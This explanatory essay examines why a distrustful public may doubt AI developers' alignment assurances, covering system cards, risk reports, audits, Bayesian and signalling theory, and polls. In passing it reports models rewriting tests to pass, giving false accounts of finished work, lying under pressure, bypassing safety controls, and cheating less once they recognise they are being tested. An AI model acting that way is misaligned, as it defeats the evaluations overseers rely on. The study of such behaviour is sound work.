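# How distrust of AI developers affects whether alignment assurances are believed

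## What alignment assurances are and why the public cannot check them

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the aims and keeps to the limits its designers intend. The term is mostly used for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because nobody writes out their behaviour line by line. Instead, a developer, meaning a company that trains and releases AI models, feeds the model enormous amounts of text and then rewards it for answers that score well. The resulting model usually does what the company wanted, but sometimes it does something that only scores well. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program may rewrite the tests so that the faulty program passes. Computer Weekly quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that why models behave in certain ways is "often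 difficult to predict, even for developers". Developers therefore have to test their models to learn how they behave, and then they report the results to everyone else.

An alignment assurance is any statement or document meant to convince outsiders that a model is aligned or that its risks are under control. Most people who hear one cannot check it, so they have to decide whether to take the speaker's word, and many distrust the speaker.

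Alignment in this sense means that a model does what its designers intend, so proof of alignment does little to reassure a person who dislikes the designers' goals.

### The forms an assurance takes

The shortest form of alignment assurance is the public safety claim, a sentence or two in a launch announcement, an interview or testimony. When the American developer Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, including deception, was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8", an earlier model. To check this claim, a reader would need the test conversations, the rules for grading them, the model itself and an explanation of what level counts as "low".

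A model specification is a developer's published statement of how its model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving in January from a simple list to a text meant to teach the chatbot how to think. Anyone can read such a statement of intent and object to it, and people do, often on political grounds, but reading it does not show whether the model follows it. Anyone with an account can try a few questions on the public version, but this reveals very little about a system that answers millions of questions.

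Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, a technical account of the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to honesty. The company states there that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. It gives direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, only to vetted people and organisations, so an ordinary reader could not repeat many of the tests even with the skill and the money.

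A risk report goes further than the card by arguing from the test results to a conclusion about how likely serious harm is. In Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the company estimated how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed against the company's monitoring and security. It put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, but did not think they were dangerous at that level of capability. The company removed some passages from the public version because they could help people misuse the model or were commercially sensitive. Its own technical staff could read the full text, and it promised the same access to some outside reviewers, whom it would also ask whether the cuts were appropriate.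 Members of the public can follow the reasoning but have to trust that the removed passages would not undermine it. The format had become more elaborate by August. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations, one of which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

OpenAI aims to produce safety cases, which engineers in other dangerous industries already use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes them as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The company calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. To check a safety case, a reader would need the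 evidence for every step and enough expertise to notice a missing one.

In an audit, someone examines the claims and practices behind all these documents. It is a self-audit if the developer does it and an external audit if an outside body does. External audits are meant to provide verification, which is any procedure by which someone other than the claimant can establish whether a claim is true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification requires deep access to information the public never sees. Developers can also combine internal and external review. Anthropic released its first misalignment risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Even with an external audit, readers still have to judge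 the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor got to see.

### One assurance on its way to the public

Suppose a developer announces, "This model will not deceive its users." This example is invented, but each stage the announcement goes through has real counterparts from 2025 and 2026.

An assurance that a model does not deceive its users begins as an internal test. Engineers decide what deception would look like. They might then write a few thousand situations in which lying would benefit the model, such as having to report on a task it failed, run the model through them, and have a second model grade the transcripts. The results are rarely a clear yes or no. In Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found fewer false claims of finished work than in previous models and no long-range strategic deception. It also found the model less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors. When following an operator's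 instructions meant lying and the harm looked small, the model complied more often. Whether such a model deceives its users depends on which behaviors count as deception.

A model may also notice that it is being tested and act differently as a result. Anthropic's investigators judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated behaviour tests. The figure comes from Anthropic's own card for the model. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card contains little or nothing on whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. An outside experiment gives some idea of how large the effect could be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher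 peralice (2026) took a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 tended to cheat and added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). The experiment took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

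The same work shows how hard the grading is. When peralice skimmed the transcripts that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be wrong, because the model's account of its own solution sounded honest. A closer reading showed that the account was false, since its numbers differed from those in the model's code. Staff who have the transcripts can check them this closely, but everyone else has to trust that they did, that they chose revealing situations to test, and that they did not leave out the bad results.

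Someone then summarizes the long list of rates and caveats in a paragraph, and someone else, perhaps in marketing, reduces the paragraph to a sentence. "Rarely deceived anyone in the situations we tried" can become "will not deceive". Errors happen at this stage even when nobody wants to mislead. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because its executive summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the body of the document gave it as "very low". The error made the company look worse, so it was hardly an attempt to mislead. A reader could have caught it by comparing the two passages. The summary is the only stage where the public can do some checking, because readers cannot compare the body of the card with the tests.

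The developer may then bring in an outside reviewer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, named four organisations whose staff would examine the company's safety work from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, was assigned a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, which is close to the invented claim. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. OpenAI approves the staff whom Transluce sends and decides on each request for further access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside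 the company. The unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also disclose which requests OpenAI turned down and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions.

These are better terms than outsiders used to get. Until recently, reviewers often saw only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this misses some of the worst risks, which can arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally. Still, a citizen who relies on Transluce's verdict is trusting that Transluce is competent and independent, and that the material OpenAI selected was representative.

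News reports come after that, written in limited space and often with little time. When Anthropic published its August risk report, Axios and most other outlets led with the company's decision to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In June, a discrepancy between the same two phrases had been a clerical error. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argued that the coverage had overlooked the most serious disclosure in the report, the one in its headline. News can also appear before there are any findings to report. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) came out in mid-November, before Transluce was due to start work in December. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in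 September, but that the assessors would get much less. One critic pointed out that none of them could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

A member of the public who reads a headline about a model's alignment can talk to the model herself, but she would not notice a successful deception. She is also unlikely to see rare behaviour. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 got around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the internal exchanges the company monitored. At that rate, someone who read ten thousand exchanges would expect to find less than one case. She can still judge the people telling her the model is aligned, using whatever she knows about them.

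### Truth, credibility and legitimacy

A developer's credibility is how far people take its word as evidence that a claim is true. People may believe a developer's assurance that its model does not deceive them when the assurance is false, or doubt it when it is true. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems. Because people infer trustworthiness from limited cues, they can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or fail to trust one that does. The same holds for companies. A developer that puts on a show of safety work without the practice behind it, which critics call safety-washing, is trying to gain credibility that the facts would not support. A careful developer with a bad reputation may not be believed even when its assurances are true.

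Legitimacy is people's acceptance of a body's right to decide, even when they disagree with the decision. Our citizen might believe every number in the system card and still hold that a private company has no right to decide how much risk of deception the rest of the country should live with. Better tests would not change that view. She might also accept a regulator's authority to approve the model while thinking the regulator made the wrong decision.

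Everett and colleagues draw on a standard psychological model in which people decide whether to trust someone by judging their ability, integrity and benevolence. Someone who doubts a developer's ability suspects that its engineers cannot build a test that catches a clever model, while someone who doubts its integrity suspects that they caught one and kept quiet. A longer system card may ease doubts about ability, but it does much less to ease doubts about integrity, since a dishonest company could write a long system card too.

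Distrust here means expecting a party to mislead or harm. People who have never heard of Anthropic have no opinion of it, so they do not distrust it. But if a pollster asks how much they trust the company, they may answer "not much", as might people who have followed it for years and think its executives are liars. Reassuring information can fill the first group's gap in knowledge, but the second group may see it as another attempt to fool them. Their distrust may be reasonable, since the company profits when people believe it.

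Political distrust arises from an organisation's perceived political side or its ties to those in power. One voter might discount a safety claim because she thinks the company's staff are all progressives, another because he has seen its chief executive with the president. Neither judgement has much to do with how the model behaved in testing, and an election could reverse both even if the model stayed the same. People can also distrust an auditor for political reasons, so giving the audit to a government agency may reassure half the public while alienating the other half.

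### How researchers measure belief

Most of the evidence on these matters comes from asking people questions, in one of three ways.

In an ordinary survey, researchers ask a sample of people the same questions and use the answers to estimate what the whole population thinks. With a random sample of a thousand, the margin of error is about three percentage points. A survey can show how common distrust is and which groups share it, but it is poor at showing causes. If Republicans and Democrats differ in their trust of a developer, the reason may be party, age or where they get their news. People also do not always act on what they tell a pollster. Everett and colleagues cite a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either.

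A survey experiment tests for causes by giving respondents different information at random. Half might read that a developer has found its model honest, while the other half also read that an outside laboratory confirmed it. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, party and everything else, so any difference in belief beyond random noise is caused by the added information. Researchers can vary the laboratory's political leaning in the same way. The weakness is that respondents read one short text, once, about a company that may not exist, and a year of headlines could affect them quite differently.

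A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Respondents see two profiles side by side, such as two ways of auditing an AI model, and choose the one they would trust more. A computer randomly sets each profile's features, such as who does the audit, who pays, how much the auditor may see, and whether the results are public. After several thousand choices, researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. If, hypothetically, people chose profiles with a government auditor 56% of the time and profiles with a self-audit 44% of the time, switching from a self-audit to a government auditor would raise a profile's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, averaged over all the other features. The method can only measure the effects of features the researchers include. The average can also mislead on this subject, because a government auditor who attracts one party's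 voters and repels the other's by the same amount will appear to make no difference unless the researchers also report results for each party.

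## Theories of how people weigh the word of a source they distrust

A person who cannot check an assurance can still learn something from it if the speaker would have been less likely to give it were it false. Bayesian updating, a rule from probability theory, specifies how much she should learn. Few people do the arithmetic in their heads, but the rule gives a standard to compare them with, and it shows that how much they should learn depends heavily on what they think of the speaker.

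### The arithmetic of an assurance

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.60 chance that a new model is safe, and its developer then says that it is. She believes the company would say this 95% of the time if the model were safe and 80% of the time if it were not, since it might miss a fault, or find one and keep quiet. (These numbers are invented.) Across 1,000 such models, the company would vouch for 570 of the 600 safe ones and 320 of the 400 unsafe ones. Of those 890 assurances, 570 would be true, so hearing one should raise her estimate only slightly, from 0.60 to 0.64.

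Let p be her starting belief that the model is safe, a the chance of hearing "safe" when it is safe, and b the chance of hearing "safe" when it is unsafe. Her new belief is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). For a given starting belief, her new belief depends only on the ratio of a to b. For this developer the ratio is 95 to 80, which is close to even.

Now an outside auditor reports that the model is safe. The reader thinks this auditor would pass 90% of safe models and only 20% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If she had heard only the auditor, her belief that the model is safe would have risen from 0.60 to 0.87.

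Her neighbour also starts at 0.60 and reads the same report, but he thinks there is an even chance that the auditor is captured, meaning that it serves the company it is supposed to examine. He thinks a captured auditor would say "safe" 95% of the time whatever it found. Averaging the two possibilities, he expects a favourable report 92.5% of the time if the model is safe and 57.5% of the time if it is not, so his belief that it is safe rises only to 0.71. The neighbours agreed about the model before they read the report and are now 16 points apart. Neither has made a mistake. They differ because they disagree about the auditor, and a longer report on the model's behaviour would not resolve that disagreement.

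| Who reports | Says "safe" if the model is safe | Says "safe" if it is unsafe | Belief after "safe" | Belief after "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 95% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Auditor the reader trusts | 90% | 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Same auditor, even odds of capture | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Very cautious auditor | 70% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.32 |

After an unfavourable report (last column), the neighbours almost agree again, at 0.16 and 0.21, because neither an honest auditor nor a captured one would often condemn a safe model. The developer's own admission of a problem would also change people's beliefs a lot, although its reassurance does not. So a consistent reader can react much more strongly to bad news than to good. The very cautious auditor fails models readily, including three in ten safe ones, so its approval is the strongest evidence of safety.

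The suspicious neighbour also revises his opinion of the auditor. A favourable report raises his estimate that the auditor is captured from 0.50 to 0.61, because captured auditors give favourable reports more often than honest ones do. An unfavourable report would instead lower it to 0.12. A second favourable report on the model from the same auditor would raise his belief that the model is safe only from 0.71 to 0.73, even if the auditor redid its tests from scratch. If the second report came from a different auditor, which he thought just as likely to be captured but independently of the first, his belief would rise to 0.80.

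An assurance can even make a listener less confident that a model is safe. Someone who thinks companies issue such statements mainly when they have something to hide might expect one 60% of the time from the maker of a safe model and 90% of the time from the maker of an unsafe one. If her initial probability that the model is safe is 0.60, hearing the assurance should lower it to 0.50.

### Cheap talk

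The arithmetic takes the reader's percentages as given. Economists have tried to derive them from the speaker's incentives. They call talk "cheap" when sending a message costs the speaker nothing, whether it is true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) modelled a well-informed sender and a receiver who acts on her message, where the two want somewhat different things. In every equilibrium, meaning an arrangement in which neither would gain by changing their behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

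Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, gives a formula for a simple case. Safety is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and the developer would like the public's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. If the public took exact figures at face value, the developer would add 0.1 to each, and the public would learn to ignore them. By Wolitzky's formula, the developer can credibly choose between at most two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The public then estimates 0.15 or 0.65, the middle of each range. A developer whose model's safety is exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it gains nothing by switching messages. With a bias of 0.25 or more, no message conveys any information.

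Talk is also uninformative when the only question is yes or no and the sender wants the same response whatever the truth is. A company launching a product is in roughly that position, since it wants the public to believe the product is safe whether or not it is. Something else must explain why the developer in the worked example still had a little credibility, such as engineers who would refuse to sign a false statement or a court that might punish one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places such cases between cheap talk, in which anyone can lie without penalty, and verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker may withhold facts but cannot misstate them. A system card falls between the two, because outsiders cannot check most of it but a leak or a lawsuit could expose a false figure.

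Wolitzky describes an exception, in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer can believe her about which is better because she has no reason to prefer either answer, and in the example the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a developer might be more believable when it ranks its model's weaknesses than when it says how safe the model is overall. However, Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, since even a slight preference between the answers could determine what the seller says. A developer that finds one weakness more embarrassing than another has such a preference.

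### Which gestures would a dishonest company avoid?

A company whose word is doubted can try to prove its sincerity with something expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed that a signal must also be harder for some senders than for others. In his example, half the workers are worth 1 to an employer and the other half 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart. Education does not make them more productive, but a given amount of it takes the better workers half as much effort. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y units of education and 1 to everybody else. After subtracting the effort, a weaker worker who studies ends up with 2 − y, which is less than the 1 he would get without studying if y is more than 1. A better worker ends up with 2 − y/2, which is more than 1 if y is less than 2. So if y is between 1 and 2, only the better workers study, and the employer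 can tell the groups apart. If education took both groups the same effort, either both would study or neither would, and the employer could not distinguish them.

Signalling can also be pure waste. In Spence's example, everyone would earn 1.5 without signalling, and with it even the better workers end up with less after paying for their education.

A safety gesture therefore does well on Spence's test if it would cost an insincere company more than a sincere one. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea of costly signals to AI in 2023 and sorted them into four kinds: public commitments that tie the sender's hands, costs sunk at the start, costs due in instalments, and costs the sender can later recover. Many familiar gestures in these categories do badly on Spence's test.

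A long system card may be a poor signal of sincerity because it can cost a sincere company more than an insincere one, which can skimp on the tests. A large donation to safety research costs both the same. Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* discusses this sort of spending, which economists call burning money, and contrasts it with Spence's signals, whose cost depends on what the sender knows. Burning money can still be informative if an honest company has more to gain from being believed, but there is no obvious reason why it would. Building laboratories to study a model's inner workings looks slightly better as a signal, because only a company that means to use them gets some of its money back in safer products.

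A promise is risky to make only if people can tell when it is broken. In their voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to advancing safety research. It is hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise this general. To score companies, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) had to turn the promises into specific criteria, such as whether a company names a trust and safety team and gives it power. A promise not to release a model that fails a named test, with the results going to an outsider, would be much riskier for a company that expected to fail.

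Letting in an examiner who can publish its findings is the gesture that comes closest to meeting Spence's condition, because a company with something to hide expects to lose more from it than a company without. Accepting legal liability for harm works the same way. But each limit on the examiner shrinks that difference. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce, which lets OpenAI decide on requests for further access, would put a company with secrets at less risk than an unrestricted search. Transluce's right to disclose refusals restores some of the difference, since readers can then treat a refusal as bad news.

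Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, describes a difficulty that Spence's job market does not have. Signals that demand little of a company are easy to fake, but a signal demanding enough to be credible may leave any company that sends it too far behind its rivals. Signals also become less reliable once companies know that outsiders reward a particular score or certificate, because companies then have a reason to get it without the conduct it used to indicate. Rosenstock adds that a signal can mislead without being a deliberate lie, because people's interpretation of a statement can drift from what the sender intended. The reader's 80% may therefore have several causes, only some of which involve dishonesty.

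### Ability, motives and shared values

Psychologists have mostly asked people which sources they trust and looked for what those sources have in common. The best-known answer is ability, benevolence and integrity, a model that Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed in 1995 and that Everett and colleagues apply to AI. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, found much the same three qualities in research on risk: whether a source knows the subject, cares about the public and is open. In their own postal surveys on mobile phones and contaminated land, people trusted scientists and doctors far more than business or government. Politicians and industry generally score worst on care and honesty.

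The 80% in the worked example combines doubts about the developer's ability with doubts about its integrity. A reader who attributes the whole figure to concealment has no reason to change her mind when the company hires more engineers. A company also cannot count on openness about the technology itself to win trust. According to Everett and colleagues, the evidence is mixed on whether making AI systems easier to interpret increases trust in them.

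Timothy Earle and George Cvetkovich put shared values at the centre instead. Most people cannot assess an expert's competence, they argued, so they ask whether the expert seems to care about the same things as they do. A later model by Michael Siegrist, Earle and Heinz Gutscher kept both elements. As Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008), in *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, summarise it, trust in an adviser's competence depends on how good the earlier advice was, and trust in the adviser's motives depends on similarity of values. This would explain a result that puzzled Eiser and White. Their respondents said they knew more than their peers about the risks of mobile phones, yet they put a lot of trust in what friends and family told them about those risks. (Eiser and White suspect that people were really answering whether they trusted their friends in general.)

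Political distrust looks like this kind of judgement about values. Cheap-talk theory gives it some justification, because a sender can credibly say more when their aims are closer to the receiver's. But the aims have to be relevant to the claim. An engineer's vote for the other party might be a reason to doubt her account of how a chatbot should discuss abortion, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt her count of how often the chatbot lied about finishing a task. People who use values as a shortcut may not distinguish between these kinds of claims.

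It is uncertain how much weight all this deserves. Siegrist (2021) reviewed the field in *Trust and Risk Perception* and concluded that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group surveyed, and that most of the studies are surveys, which reveal little about causes. For example, someone may trust a technology's managers because they already think the technology is safe.

### Is trust lost faster than it is gained?

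In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust takes a long time to build but can be destroyed by a single mishap. He and his colleagues had shown people 45 pieces of good or bad news about the management of a nuclear power plant, such as that it kept good records or poor ones, and asked how each would change their trust. Eiser and White re-analysed the answers on a scale from −7 to +7 and found that bad news lowered trust by 4.73 on average, while good news raised it by 3.07.

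Later studies suggest that whether bad news affects trust more than good news depends on people's prior beliefs. This matters for AI developers because any large company will have some bad news sooner or later, and they would be in serious trouble if bad news always counted for more. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. They too found that bad news counted for more overall, but people with clear views for or against mostly interpreted events to fit those views, and opponents outnumbered supporters. Among people in the middle, bad news still counted for more. When Eiser and White attributed the same kinds of events to either the nuclear or the pharmaceutical industry, bad news had the larger effect for nuclear power and good news had the larger effect for pharmaceuticals,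 which people viewed less negatively.

The effect of news on trust also depends on whether it concerns a single event or a standing policy. White and Eiser (2005) compared the two in *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*. In their new study of nuclear power, good events raised trust by 0.83 on a scale from −3 to +3 and bad events lowered it by 1.55, but good and bad policies had almost equal effects, 1.69 and 1.68. They think people respond to how informative the news is. A year without an accident is likely even at a badly run plant, so it is weak evidence of good management, but falsified records are strong evidence of bad management because they are rare at a well-run plant. This is the same idea as the Bayesian ratio, and it would explain why undecided people give bad news more weight without assuming they are biased.

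Similarly, among the favourable statements in Slovic's list, the one describing a local board with the authority to close the plant raised trust most, and the one describing gifts to local charities raised it least. A board that can close the plant is a bigger threat to a bad manager than to a good one, while a donation costs both the same.

These experiments asked people to imagine how their trust would change, which is weak evidence of how it changes after a real accident. Eiser had sent out a survey on nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and he and his colleagues questioned the same people again afterwards. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones very well. This is somewhat reassuring for a company people trust, but it also suggests that one good audit will not change much for a company they distrust.

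White and Johnson (2010), in *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers*, come closest to combining the two traditions. They propose that people judge hazard managers by whether the managers can tell safe situations from dangerous ones, assume danger when unsure, and are open about what happened. They tested this with three experiments and four surveys. The preference for managers who assume danger also makes sense arithmetically, because a manager who readily calls things unsafe, like the cautious auditor, gives stronger evidence of safety when they call something safe.

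### Motivated reasoning

These theories could make people look more sensible than they are. The neighbour may doubt the auditor because he dislikes AI companies and wants the report to be wrong, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In an influential 1990 review, Ziva Kunda argued that people reach the conclusions they want to reach, but only as far as they can find reasons that would look respectable to an outsider. "The auditor is captured" is such a reason, and it is hard to disprove.

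Motivated reasoning can also produce too much trust. *The Dark Side of Institutional Trust* notes that people may want to believe their institutions deserve trust so much that they believe it without evidence. Someone who uses a chatbot every day for her work has a similar motive to trust its developer.

Most of the evidence above cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from honest updating. Opponents of genetically modified food who dismissed good news about it may have been protecting their opinion. But they may also have had grounds to think that good news from that industry was unreliable, in which case a Bayesian would have dismissed it too. Thinking worse of an auditor after an unwelcome verdict does not prove bias either, since the neighbour's suspicion rightly rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

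The rule does, however, require a consistent reader's confidence before the report to equal the average confidence he expects to have after it. The neighbour expects a favourable report with probability 0.785, which would raise his confidence to 0.71, and an unfavourable one with probability 0.215, which would lower it to 0.21. The weighted average is 0.60, where he started. So no opinion of the auditor can justify losing confidence in the model after a favourable report ("they're covering something up") and also after an unfavourable one.

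A survey experiment could look for motivated reasoning. Researchers would tell everyone that an audit had taken place, so that the audit itself was not news, and ask how likely the auditor was to pass a safe model and an unsafe one. Then they would reveal a verdict chosen at random. If people changed their views about as much as their own answers implied, they would be treating the verdict as evidence. If they revised their view of the auditor much more than those answers allowed, and always in the direction that preserved their opinion of AI companies, that would suggest motivated reasoning. Paying people for accurate answers would help, because someone already giving her best estimate would have no reason to change it, while someone favoring a side might answer more honestly. Even then, the percentages people give before the verdict could be the product of years of motivated reasoning,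 which a single experiment would not detect.

### Well-placed trust and ethics washing

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures that more trust is a foolish aim, although developers and governments often talk as if low trust were the problem. She thinks people should trust those who are trustworthy and no one else, so they need a way to tell who is trustworthy. For O'Neill, that means being competent, honest and reliable in the particular matter at hand. She is sceptical of transparency for its own sake, because publishing many documents that nobody can assess may leave people no better able to judge, and may even help to mislead them.

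In the worked example, if developers would call 80% of unsafe models safe, the reader who stays at 0.64 is right. An advertising campaign that raised her estimate to 0.87 without changing their practice would leave her worse informed, even if trust surveys improved. To raise her estimate honestly, a developer would have to lower the 80% and let her see that it had. O'Neill gives similar advice, pointing to shops that accept returns without asking questions. These shops make themselves vulnerable to customers and give them some evidence of good faith.

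Philosophers writing about ethics washing study companies that try to raise trust without changing their practice. They usually define it as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting on it sufficiently, and safety-washing is the same thing applied to safety. Some also require a bad motive, such as heading off regulation. Motive might matter for blame, but outsiders cannot see it, so a definition based on conduct is more useful to someone deciding what to believe. Such a definition also covers cases where staff mean well but the rest of the company ignores their advice.

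A standard example is the advisory council that Google announced on 26 March 2019 to help it carry out its AI principles. The members were unpaid outsiders who would have met four times a year and given advice that the company was free to disregard. Google dissolved the council after nine days because of objections to some members, and its development work carried on. That suggests a practical test of any ethics or safety team, which is whether the company's other departments would have to work differently without it. A team that can block a release passes this test, but it may still be too small for the job, or the company may bypass it when a deadline is close.

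The opposite mistake is to dismiss all ethics work in companies as public relations, which the legal scholar Elettra Bietti has called ethics bashing. A reader who does this treats every assurance as equally likely to come from a careful developer or a careless one, so nothing a careful developer does can count in its favour. Refusing to believe a developer is reasonable when careful and careless companies make the same gestures equally often. But if a company accepts an examiner whom a careless rival would turn away, the reader has some evidence that the company is careful and should trust it at least a little more.

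## What opinion surveys show about trust in AI developers and their overseers

Pollsters usually ask whether people trust AI companies or have confidence in them, not how often people think a developer would call an unsafe model safe. The answers roughly indicate how many people start with some trust in developers and how many start with none. Most of these polls are American.

### Levels of trust

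The largest survey, the Anthropic Public Record, comes from an AI developer. The polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025, and Anthropic (2026) published the first results. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 19% for state and local government, 20% each for the federal government and international bodies, and 43% for independent experts. The large sample keeps the sampling error to about 0.6 percentage points either way, and an AI company has little reason to exaggerate public distrust of AI companies.

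But this question is about decisions, so it measures legitimacy at least as much as credibility. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) measures credibility more directly. The group, which campaigns on technology policy, asked 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 whether they trusted the companies developing AI to "adequately prioritize safety". Only 12% did, while 70% distrusted them and 19% weren't sure.

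It is hard to tell how much of this is active distrust and how much is a lack of any opinion. The best clue is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from September, which offered four degrees of trust in the leaders of AI companies. Three percent of Americans had a lot, 21% some, 29% "not so much" and 45% none at all. A person who has barely heard of these companies might well choose "not so much". "None at all" is a stronger answer, though some of the people who chose it may trust no business leaders of any kind. In December, Ludwig (2026) reported in *Key finding* for the Pew Research Center that only a small share of Americans were confident that the people running tech companies would put the public interest first, though those people are a wider group than the heads of AI developers.

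Trust in AI itself is separate from trust in its developers, since a person can find a chatbot reliable for her work and still expect its maker to hide bad news. In a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal and 58% trusted it little or not at all. In Anthropic's survey, the roughly 6% of respondents who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution listed, including AI companies, more than other respondents did. Experience may have reassured them, or trusting people may take up new technology sooner. These daily users were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved (74% against 71%).

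Many people also doubt developers' motives when developers ask for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults. Asked about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43% thought the proposals were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. A developer that calls for regulation to prove its sincerity therefore persuades about 9% of people, or 24% counting those who saw both motives equally.

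The same survey asked about a single model, whose safety Anthropic and the US government were then disputing. If they had to pick, 30% of respondents would trust the government more to determine whether the model was safe and 14% would trust Anthropic more, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) summarizes this as Americans trusting the government twice as much as Anthropic. That comparison covers only the 44% who gave an answer, and it doesn't measure how much they trust the government, since someone who trusts neither side can still think one of them is worse.

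Most Britons also have negative opinions of AI firms, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, although tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reports that three in five aren't fans of the AI giants. Britain has different parties and a different government, so American politics can't fully explain the companies' low standing. Comparing AI with other industries also makes its low ratings easier to interpret. However, an unfavourable opinion isn't quite the same as distrust, because someone might dislike AI firms for their effect on artists' incomes and still believe their test results.

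### Who people would rather have in charge

How developers rank in trust against governments and experts depends on the task and on the other options in the survey. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with America's technological lead, asked who should test AI systems before release. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% wanted independent experts to do it, 48% the government and 37% each company. Respondents could evidently choose more than one, which means many of those who wanted a company to test its own model also wanted someone else to. Independent experts also came first in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where respondents picked the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI.

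| Poll | Job | AI companies | Government | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Decide how AI is developed and used | 15% | 20% (federal) | 43% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Test systems before release | 37% | 48% | 72% |
| Navigator Research, October 2026 | Regulate AI (three choices) | 21% | 33% (a new federal agency) | 48% |

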